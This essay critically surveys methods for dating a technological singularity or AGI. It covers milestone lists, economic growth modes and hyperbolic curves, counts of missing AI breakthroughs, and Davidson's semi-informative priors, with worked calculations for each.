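| Add the smartphone, dated 2007 | 2037 |
| Date AI to 2012, the year of AlexNet | 2025 |
| Date fire to a million years before 2000 | 2044 |

The extrapolated date depends almost entirely on the dates assigned to recent breakthroughs, so an error of 300,000 years in the date for the first use of fire matters less than a disagreement over whether AI arrived in 2012 or 2023. Historians have had the least time to assess these recent dates.

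The result also depends on how the forecaster averages. The calculation above uses only the first and last gaps, because the others cancel out. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 13 gaps gives an end date of about 2033. The recent gaps are longer than that line implies, so the shrinkage does seem to have weakened.

Modis takes this weakening as the start of a decline. He fits the same bell-shaped curve as in 2002, and the peak now falls just before the AI milestone. He expects the next milestone in about 2050 and the following one around 2085. But the most recent gap is still the shortest on the list, so the longer gaps he predicts have not yet appeared.

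We can also test the method by using only the milestones up to an earlier date. With those up to the industrial revolution, the averaging calculation puts the singularity in 1995. With those up to 1903 it gives 1971, and with those up to 1949 it gives 1980. All three dates have passed without a singularity. These tests are biased in the method's favor, because they use a list that Modis drew up much later, and a forecaster in 1903 would probably have included events that we now ignore.

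### Why recent events crowd together

The most obvious explanation for shrinking gaps is that people remember recent events better. Modis raised this objection himself in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), after someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. If events seem less important simply because time has passed, any generation that lists breakthroughs will find that the gaps shrink toward its own present.

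In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that a historian in 1525 might have picked the printing press (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, and if the gaps had kept halving, history would have converged in about 1540.

Schmidhuber had produced such a pattern himself. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) places major events at distances from 2040 that halve each time, measured in human lifetimes. Writing comes 64 lifetimes before 2040, printing in China 16, and the end of the Cold War half a lifetime. He allowed each date an error of about 10%. At this spacing, those margins cover 30% of the years in the series, so nearly a third of events picked at random would fit. He added that recent events always seem to accelerate,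 and suggested that this might be why there have always been prophets.

A list can produce the pattern even without faulty memory. Suppose an author tries to cover all of human history evenly by picking one event from about a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each is a tenth of the one before, so the remaining gaps add up to ten years and the series ends in the year the list is made, whether that is 1525 or today.

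Modis's procedure resembles this recipe. His intervals lengthen steadily into the past and each yields one milestone, so older milestones are bound to be further apart. He argued that the intervals followed clusters in the data. But Sagan's calendar also lists events by month, and later by second, and Modis suspected that Sagan had sometimes chosen an event just to fill a slot.

The data are thinnest for the last hundred years, the period that matters most. Of the 12 lists that Modis took from others in 2002, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis considered its recent dates unreliable. The milestones for that period came mainly from Modis's own list. In 2012 he also acknowledged that the lists were not all independent. He had relied heavily on the other lists both to date Boyer's events and to choose his own milestones, and one of those other lists was a biology professor's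 class assignment.

Modis has since defended the method against the objection that important events may have been forgotten. He argues that people are unlikely to forget the few most important events in 700,000 years, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for anything so important to have been lost. This is a fair reply, but a list can also include recent events that will later seem minor. And if the forecasts depend mainly on six milestones, the long record before them adds little support.

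### Are the milestones equally important?

To calculate complexity from the gaps between milestones, Modis has to assume that all milestones are equally important, and this assumption has strange consequences. The gap for the internet was 28 years and the gap for fire was 400,000 years, so the internet must have added about 14,000 times as much complexity as fire did. Nobody measured that ratio; it follows entirely from the definition. Modis calls the assumption a defensible simplification because he chose each milestone for having reshaped everything that came after it.

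Korotayev does not need to measure complexity, but he also gives every milestone equal weight. If recent milestones are on average less important than old ones, the rate appears to rise faster than it did. A forecaster could correct for this by counting recent events only if they are as important as agriculture, but that requires a measure of importance that does not depend on the gaps, and neither Modis nor Korotayev has one. In the example, excluding the internet as less important than agriculture would delay the projected end by about 40 years.

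### Does the agreement between lists help?

Korotayev seriously doubted these lists when he first saw them, and he still objects to many of the descriptions and dates. He changed his mind because of the agreement between Modis and Panov, who shared no sources and chose rather different events. The same simple formula fitted both lists, with almost the same constant and with end dates two years apart. In both cases it accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the rate.

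The 99.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates on these lists span about eight orders of magnitude and any formula accurate to within a factor of two for each rate will score very highly. For example, if each milestone on an invented list used up a random share of the remaining time, between a third and two thirds, a hyperbola would also account for about 99.9% of the variation.

The agreement between the authors shows that neither copied the other, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. If everyone remembers the recent past in more detail, or spreads events evenly over a logarithmic timeline, independent authors will choose different events and still get the same curve. Both lists also have a milestone around 1950 and another in the 1990s, which is enough to bring their end dates fairly close together.

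Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, examines this possibility using the Weber–Fechner law, which says that people perceive differences in proportion to the size of what they compare. A gap of ten years seems large between recent events and negligible between ancient ones. He accepts that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series by itself, but argues that real acceleration explains most of the pattern in the two lists. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since people in 1900 saw their way of life change far more within a lifetime than people did 20,000 years earlier. But forecasting a date requires knowing how much of the measured shrinkage in the gaps is real, and agreement between lists with the same bias doesn't show that.

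Other lists agree less well. Richard Coren compiled 13 "critical transitions", and when Modis fitted his logistic curve to them, the peak came out in about 1860, 130 years earlier than on Modis's own list. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement for such a short list, though he conceded that it must be partly luck. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko used a different series and method and put the singularity in 1981. Changing the method also moved the end date for both Modis's and Panov's events by more than the two years that separate Korotayev's results. Korotayev attributes much of the closeness of his dates to coincidence.

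### Nothing in the curve points to AI

Even a curve that fit the past milestones perfectly would predict only when the next one is due, not what it will be, because the forecaster uses only the milestones' dates.

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), Modis suggested that the milestone due in 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology together with a human mission to Mars. He proposed teleportation or the creation of life for 2078. He also noted that Boyer's list ended with humans devastating the environment and then disappearing, and that some scientists might find these two future events more plausible.

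Schmidhuber tried to avoid this problem by using only milestones in the history of computing. In *The New AI* (2003) he extrapolated them to an upheaval in 2015 and an end point around 2040, and called the exercise a naive guess driven by wishful thinking. AI did change greatly in the 2010s, but the change came from large neural networks trained on graphics cards rather than, as he had expected, from programs that search for provably optimal improvements.

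To get a date for AI from a list of milestones, a forecaster needs other evidence that AI is the next big change. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025), in the journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences, put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one. Korotayev's curves end in those years, but the events behind the curves would give the same dates even if nobody had built a computer that could learn.

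## Using jumps in economic growth as the pattern

Milestone lists give every event equal weight because nobody has an independent measure of importance. World economic output could provide one, since a change as large as the adoption of farming should affect how fast the economy grows. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divided history into growth modes, periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant pace. He then used past modes to estimate when a faster one might begin and how quickly the economy might grow during it.

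### Hunting, farming and industry

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so Hanson relied on estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long inferred output largely from population, because most people lived close to subsistence until the last few centuries. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones based partly on genetic evidence. This gave him 54 data points from two million BC to 2000.

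He began by modelling output as a sum of exponentials. Each term, or mode, grows at its own constant rate, and a small, fast-growing term hardly affects the total until it catches up with the larger, slower one. Farming fits this pattern, because farming populations grew for several thousand years before they came to dominate the total around 5000 BC.

The best fit had four terms, one of which doubled every 58 years and matched no familiar era. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes transitions too abrupt for the industrial revolution. Hanson therefore tried a more flexible way of combining an old economy x with a new economy y:

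output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If *a* is 1, it is a plain sum. A higher value makes the transition sharper, and a lower one makes it more gradual. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which developed alongside farming and improved it.

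| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, CES | Doublings of output, plain sum | Doublings of output, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | 3.2 | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 by 2000 | 9.2 by 2000 |

Hanson preferred the CES version, in which the shift to industry is so slow that the new mode doesn't overtake the old one until 2020. The economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and he expected the doubling time to fall towards 6.3 years as the transition finished.

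He also counted one mode from before the human economy, the growth of animal brains. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, roughly 16 times in all.

### From past modes to a date

Hanson assumed that modes resemble one another in how much output grows before the next mode takes over, and in how much faster the next one is. To get a date, he supposed that industry would last for as many doublings as some earlier mode had. Each earlier mode then gives one sample date for the end of the industrial mode:

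| Industry lasts as long as | Plain sum | CES, by growth in total output | CES, by growth of the mode's own term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unnamed mode | 1963 | – | – |
| Farming | 2032 | 1976 | 2067 |
| Hunting | 2066 | 1996 | 2075 |
| Brain growth | 2162 | 2072 | 2120 |

In the middle CES column, industry had already produced 9.2 doublings by 2000, more than farming's 7.6 or hunting's 8.9, so the dates based on farming and hunting were in the past when Hanson calculated them. Industry would need another 6.8 doublings to match the 16 of brain growth, which gives a date of 2072.

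The last column counts only the doublings of a mode's own term while that term is the largest. Farming's term was the largest from 4856 BC to 2020, long enough for 7.6 doublings at 909 years each. If industry's term is the largest from 2020 and doubles every 6.3 years, 7.6 doublings would take just under 48 years and end in 2067. The two ways of counting use the same data and fitted curve, but their farming-based dates are 91 years apart.

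A similar comparison gives an estimate of the new mode's speed. In the CES version, hunting grew about 150 times as fast as brains had, farming about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. Dividing 6.3 years by each of these ratios gives doubling times from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

These figures agree so closely partly because the CES version treats the industrial revolution as a single jump. The plain sum splits it into two smaller jumps and predicts doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The longest of these is about 160 times the shortest CES figure.

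Hanson's conclusions from this work changed over time. In June 1998 he announced the first version in a mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and suggested that a new growth mode would begin within about 50 years, with the economy doubling every one month to four years. By May 2000 he thought the world would "likely" see such a change within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In his October 2000 revision, he shortened the doubling time to "two weeks or less" but changed "will likely see" to "could see". He wrote in the abstract that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the century.

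### Testing the growth modes

Hanson tested his method by fitting the curves to data up to 1900 and predicting the twentieth century. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and output actually grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the takeover by industry in 2060 instead of 2020. But it estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as its estimate from the full data. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

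Growth since then has been slower than either version implied. In the CES formula, the growth rate at the moment of takeover is the average of the old and new rates, so by 2020 the economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years. The plain sum gives a doubling time of 15 years. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, which counts against Hanson's expectation that industrial growth was still speeding up.

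### Von Foerster's population curve

The main alternative to a series of jumps is a single hyperbola. The one Hanson fitted to his data reaches infinite output in 2004 and has an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for his own models. But his models should fit better anyway, because they have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three.

The best-known hyperbola of this kind describes population. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

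N = C / (2026.87 − t)

N is the population, t the year, and C about 180 billion. As on Korotayev's curve, each doubling takes half the remaining time, so a doubling from 1960 would take about 33 years. The doubling time would fall to five years by 2016 and to six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the paper gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, von Foerster thought some social or biological control, which he called a "people-stat", would hold the population down, so he did not expect it to become infinite.

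The curve stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, more than thirty years after publication, but its later predictions were far too high. For mid-2023 the formula gives 53 billion people, while the actual number was 8.1 billion. Growth had begun to slow long before the totals showed it. The yearly rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. As Cohen put it, von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

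*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refits the population curve with current data and again finds hyperbolic growth from 1700 to 2000, this time heading to infinity in 2030. The paper attributes the slowdown since 2000 to the approach of that limit and predicts that population will instead peak at about 8.2 billion in 2030.

Yakovenko also found that the hyperbola fits population growth only from about 1700. The curve that fits the preceding 11,000 years has its singularity in 3130. This conflicts with Scott Alexander's claim in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* that economic progress throughout history had implied a singularity in the early 21st century, give or take a century or two, so that even an ancient Egyptian could have worked out the date. Alexander was writing about output rather than population, but for most of history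 the two grew at almost the same rate.

### Roodman's model

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made the most careful attempt to fit a smooth accelerating curve. He used world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, and the core of his model is

growth rate = s × yᴮ

where y is output and s a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, as in von Foerster's curve. Any value above 0 makes output infinite at a finite date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

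A plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which affects all later growth. Most earlier studies instead fitted a fixed curve and treated departures from it as errors with no later consequences. Roodman therefore added random shocks whose effects carry forward, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, growth explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

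Starting from actual output in 2019, the fitted equation gives 2047 as the median year in which output becomes infinite, and the 95% confidence range for that median is 16 years either side. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman did not believe that number, which holds only if the equation is correct. The 16-year margin covers only the uncertainty in estimating the median from the data. It excludes how far random shocks could move the explosion in any one history and the possibility that the equation is wrong.

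Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* uses the same model to forecast a less extreme event, giving a 50% chance that world output will grow by at least 30% in a single year by 2043.

Errors in the ancient figures hardly affect Roodman's date. Raising or lowering all output figures by their estimated uncertainty, which is largest for the oldest, moves the median only to 2043 or 2050. Extending the data back a million years gives 2041. Doing that and using annual figures after 1950 gives 2060.

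Recent growth affects the forecast more. With data only up to 2000, the median date for the explosion was 2031. Adding 19 more years of fairly steady growth made the median 16 years later, so the predicted explosion was almost as far away in 2019 as it had been in 2000.

Roodman also checked how surprising each period was, given only the data before it. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his less technical account, he reports that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, while all four figures since 1990 were low. The industrial revolution was therefore a sharper break than random variation around his curve would normally produce, which favours Hanson's view that growth came in distinct modes.

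### The dispute over ancient data

All these models depend on numbers that historians have largely guessed. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined an influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as he could tell, its figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also found that the best-grounded datasets of population estimates from archaeological evidence were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but he thought a one-off change explained this at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers.

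Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that the population data for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, and illustrated the problem with a calculation. If output rose fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied output 13,000-fold. Output grew far less than that, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low and output only doubled by 1500, that slower rate implies growth of about a hundredfold over the previous 10,000 years. This is much more plausible, and it removes most of the evidence for acceleration before 1500.

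Christiano still leaned towards continuous acceleration. He thought that people who discard bad data should return to whatever they found likely beforehand, and that a smooth process with random shocks was simpler than three separate exponentials. The smooth process also fits the years after 1500 better, which have the best data. Garfinkel replied that a one-off transition need not look like a neat sum of exponentials, especially since it spread unevenly between countries. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, had also boosted population after 1500.

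Roodman mostly sided with Christiano. He objected that Garfinkel had focused on whether growth rises in exact proportion to output, even though any B above 0 leads to a singularity. He also wanted critics to state how random errors behave in their preferred model, because otherwise there is no clear way to judge whether one curve fits better than another. But he accepted that growth might accelerate in episodes, and that all the episodes might be over.

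Garfinkel makes a strong case against a long hyperbolic trend, because the oldest data cannot show one and the industrial revolution stands out even in Roodman's own test. His argument is weaker against the idea that growth could jump again, since a one-off change is still an example of a jump.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer explains acceleration as a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output fed more people. Ideas have an unusual effect on output because everyone can use them at once. In Roodman's example, doubling an economy's workers, machines and skills doubles its output, but doubling its technology as well quadruples its output. If the economy reinvests at the same rate, the next generation triples every input and multiplies output by nine.

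The loop weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children, because extra output no longer produced extra inventors at the old rate. World output kept growing fairly quickly while poorer countries caught up. But in the most advanced economies, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, according to *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

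AI could restore the loop if it can replace human workers and researchers, because an economy can build computers much faster than it can raise people. This argument about the effects of such AI comes from economic theory, and the growth record contains no information about when anyone will build it.

### What past growth can tell a forecaster

The world economy has moved to a much faster pace of growth at least once, and probably twice, so a century of growth near the recent rate doesn't mean growth must stay there. Karnofsky makes this point in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, where he argues that another explosion is plausible whether past growth accelerated smoothly or moved through a series of distinct growth modes.

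The sizes of past jumps also give a rough estimate of how fast the economy would grow after the next one. It would double in weeks if the next jump is as large as the change from farming to industry in Hanson's CES version, or in about four years if the jump is as small as the last step in his plain sum. Even the slower case means growth of 19% a year, far above any rate the world economy has sustained.

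The predicted date has much weaker support. Hanson bases it on only two completed economic modes and an analogy with animal brains, and as Karnofsky notes, there is no strong reason why modes should follow a regular pattern. At recent growth rates, an error of one doubling in the length of the industrial mode moves the date by 15 to 20 years. Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) had used a different model, based on the supply of investment, to suggest that fast growth might be about a century and a half away.

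There may also be little warning. In Hanson's illustration of a shift to an economy that doubles every two weeks, the transition raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% in relative terms in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, when growth of 4% a year would become 4.24%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. His model implies that the new sector exists earlier, already growing at its eventual speed but still too small to affect the total. For example, the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years around 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double.

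Forecasters who look for such a sector today often choose AI. Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. Once it makes up a tenth of the total, it adds at least five percentage points to annual growth, and after one more doubling it adds about ten. Computing hardware has grown at roughly that pace, which is a better fit for the slower of Hanson's predicted modes than for a doubling time of two weeks.

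Hanson suggested that the next jump might come from computers that replace human labour, but his curves contain only dates and amounts of output, and would look the same if it came from nanotechnology, which he also mentioned. The link to AI, and any date attached to it, came from the hardware forecasts he cited by Moravec and Kurzweil, who expected desktop machines to match the brain in the mid-2020s.

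## Counting the breakthroughs still missing

Forecasters can count only breakthroughs within AI research, so they don't have to argue that AI will be the next big change. They estimate how many breakthroughs are still missing and multiply that number by the usual time between them. The method suits people who think, as McCarthy did in the 1970s, that the field lacks ideas more than computing power.

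### Solomonoff's sequence

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI research, published an early forecast of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He named six future milestones and estimated how long each would take to reach.

| Milestone | Wait after the previous row |
|---|---|
| A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
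| A machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and one that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | 5 to 10 years |
| Problem solving near human level in several fields | A few years |
| A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years |
| A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years |

If the first wait is 2 to 25 years and "a few" means three, near-human problem solving arrives between 1995 and 2023, and the last milestone arrives between 2016 and 2044. Most of the spread in these dates comes from the first wait.

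Solomonoff calculated the final 11 years from two equations:

dc/dt = R x  and  d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI computers. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years while c stays at 1, and the growth rate of x rises in proportion to c. With R at 0.1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, and c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff thought hundredfold growth was very likely by then, though he didn't take the infinity literally.

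Language models have since passed the English-reading milestone without a general theory of problem solving, which Solomonoff had called the most critical bottleneck and expected to take longest. He was right that a machine would have to learn how context changes the meaning of words, because programming all the nuances by hand would be too laborious.

### One or two missing ideas

The best-known recent count comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In late 2025 he told Axios that AGI would take "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs" on top of scaling (training larger models on more data and computation). He expected it in five to ten years, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) reports that he gave the same count in January 2026, but allowed for "maybe a small handful, less than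 five" in a Bloomberg interview. In a later Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026), he put the date at 2030, give or take a year.

One of the missing ideas is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said that it "has not been cracked yet". He has also named better memory, long-term planning and world models, which let a system predict how its surroundings will behave.

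Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a fraction instead of a count of missing breakthroughs. In October 2026 he said that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

### From a count to a date

The following example is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose the list of past breakthroughs is:

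- backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each parameter in a network should change (1986)
- deep networks that clearly beat other methods at recognising images (2012)
- the transformer (2017)
- reasoning models (2024)

The gaps between past breakthroughs are 26, 5 and 7 years, an average of about 12.7. At that rate, two missing ideas would take about 25 years, or until 2052 if the wait starts at the end of 2026. The last two gaps average six years, which would shorten the wait to 12 years, or until 2038.

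Breakthroughs come at irregular intervals, however. If they come at random, at a constant average rate, the time since the last one doesn't help predict when the next will come, and the possible dates spread out widely. Each cell below gives the years by which the chance of having all the missing ideas reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Ideas missing | Mean gap of 13 years | Mean gap of 6 years |
|---|---|---|
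| 1 | 2028, 2035, 2056 | 2027, 2031, 2040 |
| 2 | 2033, 2048, 2076 | 2030, 2037, 2050 |
| 4 | 2049, 2073, 2111 | 2037, 2049, 2067 |

Even these ranges are too narrow because they treat the mean gap as known, when it is estimated from only three gaps. Allowing for that uncertainty moves the 90% date for two ideas from 2076 to about 2107.

Hassabis's forecast would be unlikely to come true at the historical pace. If two breakthroughs are missing, the same calculation gives a 4% chance that both arrive by the end of 2030 with a mean gap of 13 years, and a 14% chance with a mean gap of six. He must expect breakthroughs to come much faster than before, or the missing ones to be easier than the transformer was.

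### Laplace's rule

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the probability of AGI without judging how many ideas were missing. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received a yearly report on how much effort and computing power had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet, then asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

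He started with the rule of succession, which the French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and that any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing for 16 more years was

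65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson considered this far too high. When research begins, n is 0, so the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. The chance of it arriving within the first ten years is 91%, or 99% if each trial is a month instead of a year. Someone who knows how long ambitious research projects take would not have started with such odds.

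### Choosing the first-trial probability

His remedy was to choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, from experience with other projects. If it is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. With Davidson's central choice of N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. This calculation assumes one "virtual success", a setting that controls how strongly failures lower the estimate. Half a virtual success gives 3.6%.

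Davidson took N from four reference classes, sets of past cases similar enough to AGI to suggest how hard it might be.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to build | Above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
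| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. He adjusted his lower estimate because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. The third class works as a check, since a method that predicted many transformative inventions every decade would be unbelievable. The conjectures had the best data, but proving one may have little in common with building AGI.

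Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and preferred a starting yearly chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, which gives a probability of 1.5% to 8.9% by 2036. This starting value affects the result more than the record of failure does. If it is 1/300, 64 failed years only reduce the yearly chance to 1/364. People who put the chance by 2036 below about 5% therefore can't rely only on researchers' decades of failure. They must also believe that AGI looked extremely hard from the start.

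### Years, research effort or compute

Counting years ignores how quickly a field is growing. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, and as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far. He used percentages because the total effort required could differ by orders of magnitude.

He set the first-trial probability for research effort so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same estimate as it would using calendar years. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so AI was completing more trials than a typical field. This raised the central estimate from 4% to 8%.

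Compute was growing even faster. Davidson considered two levels of spending on the largest training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. The lower figure was soon out of date. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and at the rate of growth in training costs that Epoch AI later measured, the largest run would have passed $100 million by early 2023.

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
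|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column excludes failures before 2000, on the theory that AGI had no real chance until computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable.

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each type of trial an initial weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible 10%, then lowered the weight of versions that had made AGI by 2020 likely. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100. He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

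These numbers don't take into account what AI can do. When each calendar year counts as a trial, the result is the same whether the best system of 2020 writes essays or only plays draughts. Davidson excluded such evidence on purpose because he wanted a starting point that other evidence could adjust. Progress since 2020 is a strong reason to adjust it upwards.

Davidson also tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. In these models, the chance of success is tiny at first, rises for decades and then slowly falls. After about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the chance in the simple model, because neither model includes information about how many steps remain. Knowing that AGI takes several breakthroughs therefore changes the forecast little unless one also knows how many are done.

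### Who draws up the list?

The mean gap is the time from the first breakthrough to the last, divided by the number of gaps, so it depends largely on which events are counted. Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* begins its history of the field in 1931, when Kurt Gödel laid the foundations of theoretical computer science. Adding Gödel to the example raises the mean gap to 23 years and the wait for two ideas to 47. Adding long short-term memory, a 1997 network design for handling sequences, instead reduces the wait to 19 years. Removing reasoning models from the original example, because Scott Alexander thought them too small a change to count, gives a wait of 31 years.

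The number of missing ideas is even harder to check. In January 2025 Hassabis's examples of what AI lacked included reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and by December they included continual learning and world models, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*. These are abilities rather than ideas, and one idea might supply several abilities, or one ability might require several ideas.

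### Could scaling replace the missing ideas?

Stellar Moments reports that Hassabis sees a 50% chance that transformers alone will be enough. If they are, no breakthrough of this kind is missing, and the date depends on the growth of computing power and data.

Forecasters have overcounted missing breakthroughs before. According to *Forecasting*, many experts thought before GPT-3 that complex reasoning would require specialised architectures, but it emerged from scaling alone. In the Stanford interview that McDowell published, Hassabis said that probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years was how well transformers learned language from the internet, without acting in the world. A forecaster who shared his expectations in 2015 might well have counted learning language through action as a missing breakthrough.

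Computing power also affects the gaps between past breakthroughs. Researchers had backpropagation in 1986, but they lacked the fast graphics cards and large sets of labelled images that made deep networks successful in 2012. Some of that 26-year gap was therefore a wait for hardware and data, and the gap makes up two-thirds of the total in the example. This is a good reason to prefer the six-year average, though two gaps are hardly enough to establish it.

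### Does more research shorten the gaps?

Far more people work on AI now than in 1986. If the rate of breakthroughs is proportional to the number of researchers, and that number grows by 11% a year, a field that starts at one breakthrough every 13 years would produce two in about 12 years instead of 25.

But the easiest discoveries tend to come first. Davidson's model allows for this by giving every 1% increase in total research the same chance of success. A field that keeps growing at 11% then makes breakthroughs at a steady rate, so the wait is still 25 years. Research has to grow faster than before to shorten the wait.

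The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a model that assumes a constant rate of discovery. It counted discoveries at least as important as long short-term memory, fitted a straight line to the total since 1945, and combined this with a guess at the fraction already made. According to Epoch AI, the model gives an 8% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 and a median date after the year 3000. A straight line gives very late dates whenever the fraction is small. For example, if a quarter of the discoveries, Sutton's figure, were made between 1945 and 2026, the rest would take another 243 years. Sutton is clearly more optimistic than this. He has co-founded a company to build continually learning agents and calls the tendency of networks to forget old skills "totally curable".

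AI systems that do research could raise the rate of breakthroughs much more than hiring people can, as Solomonoff assumed in his equations. The size of this effect is uncertain even over a few years. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

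## Measuring AI capability and fitting its trend

Forecasters can also extend the trend in AI capability, evidence that Davidson left out. A measure of capability needs a long record, a link to the event being forecast, and room for scores higher than those of the best current models. Without that room, it will stop rising while AI keeps improving. It also has to put models from different years on the same scale.

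### Why single benchmarks wear out

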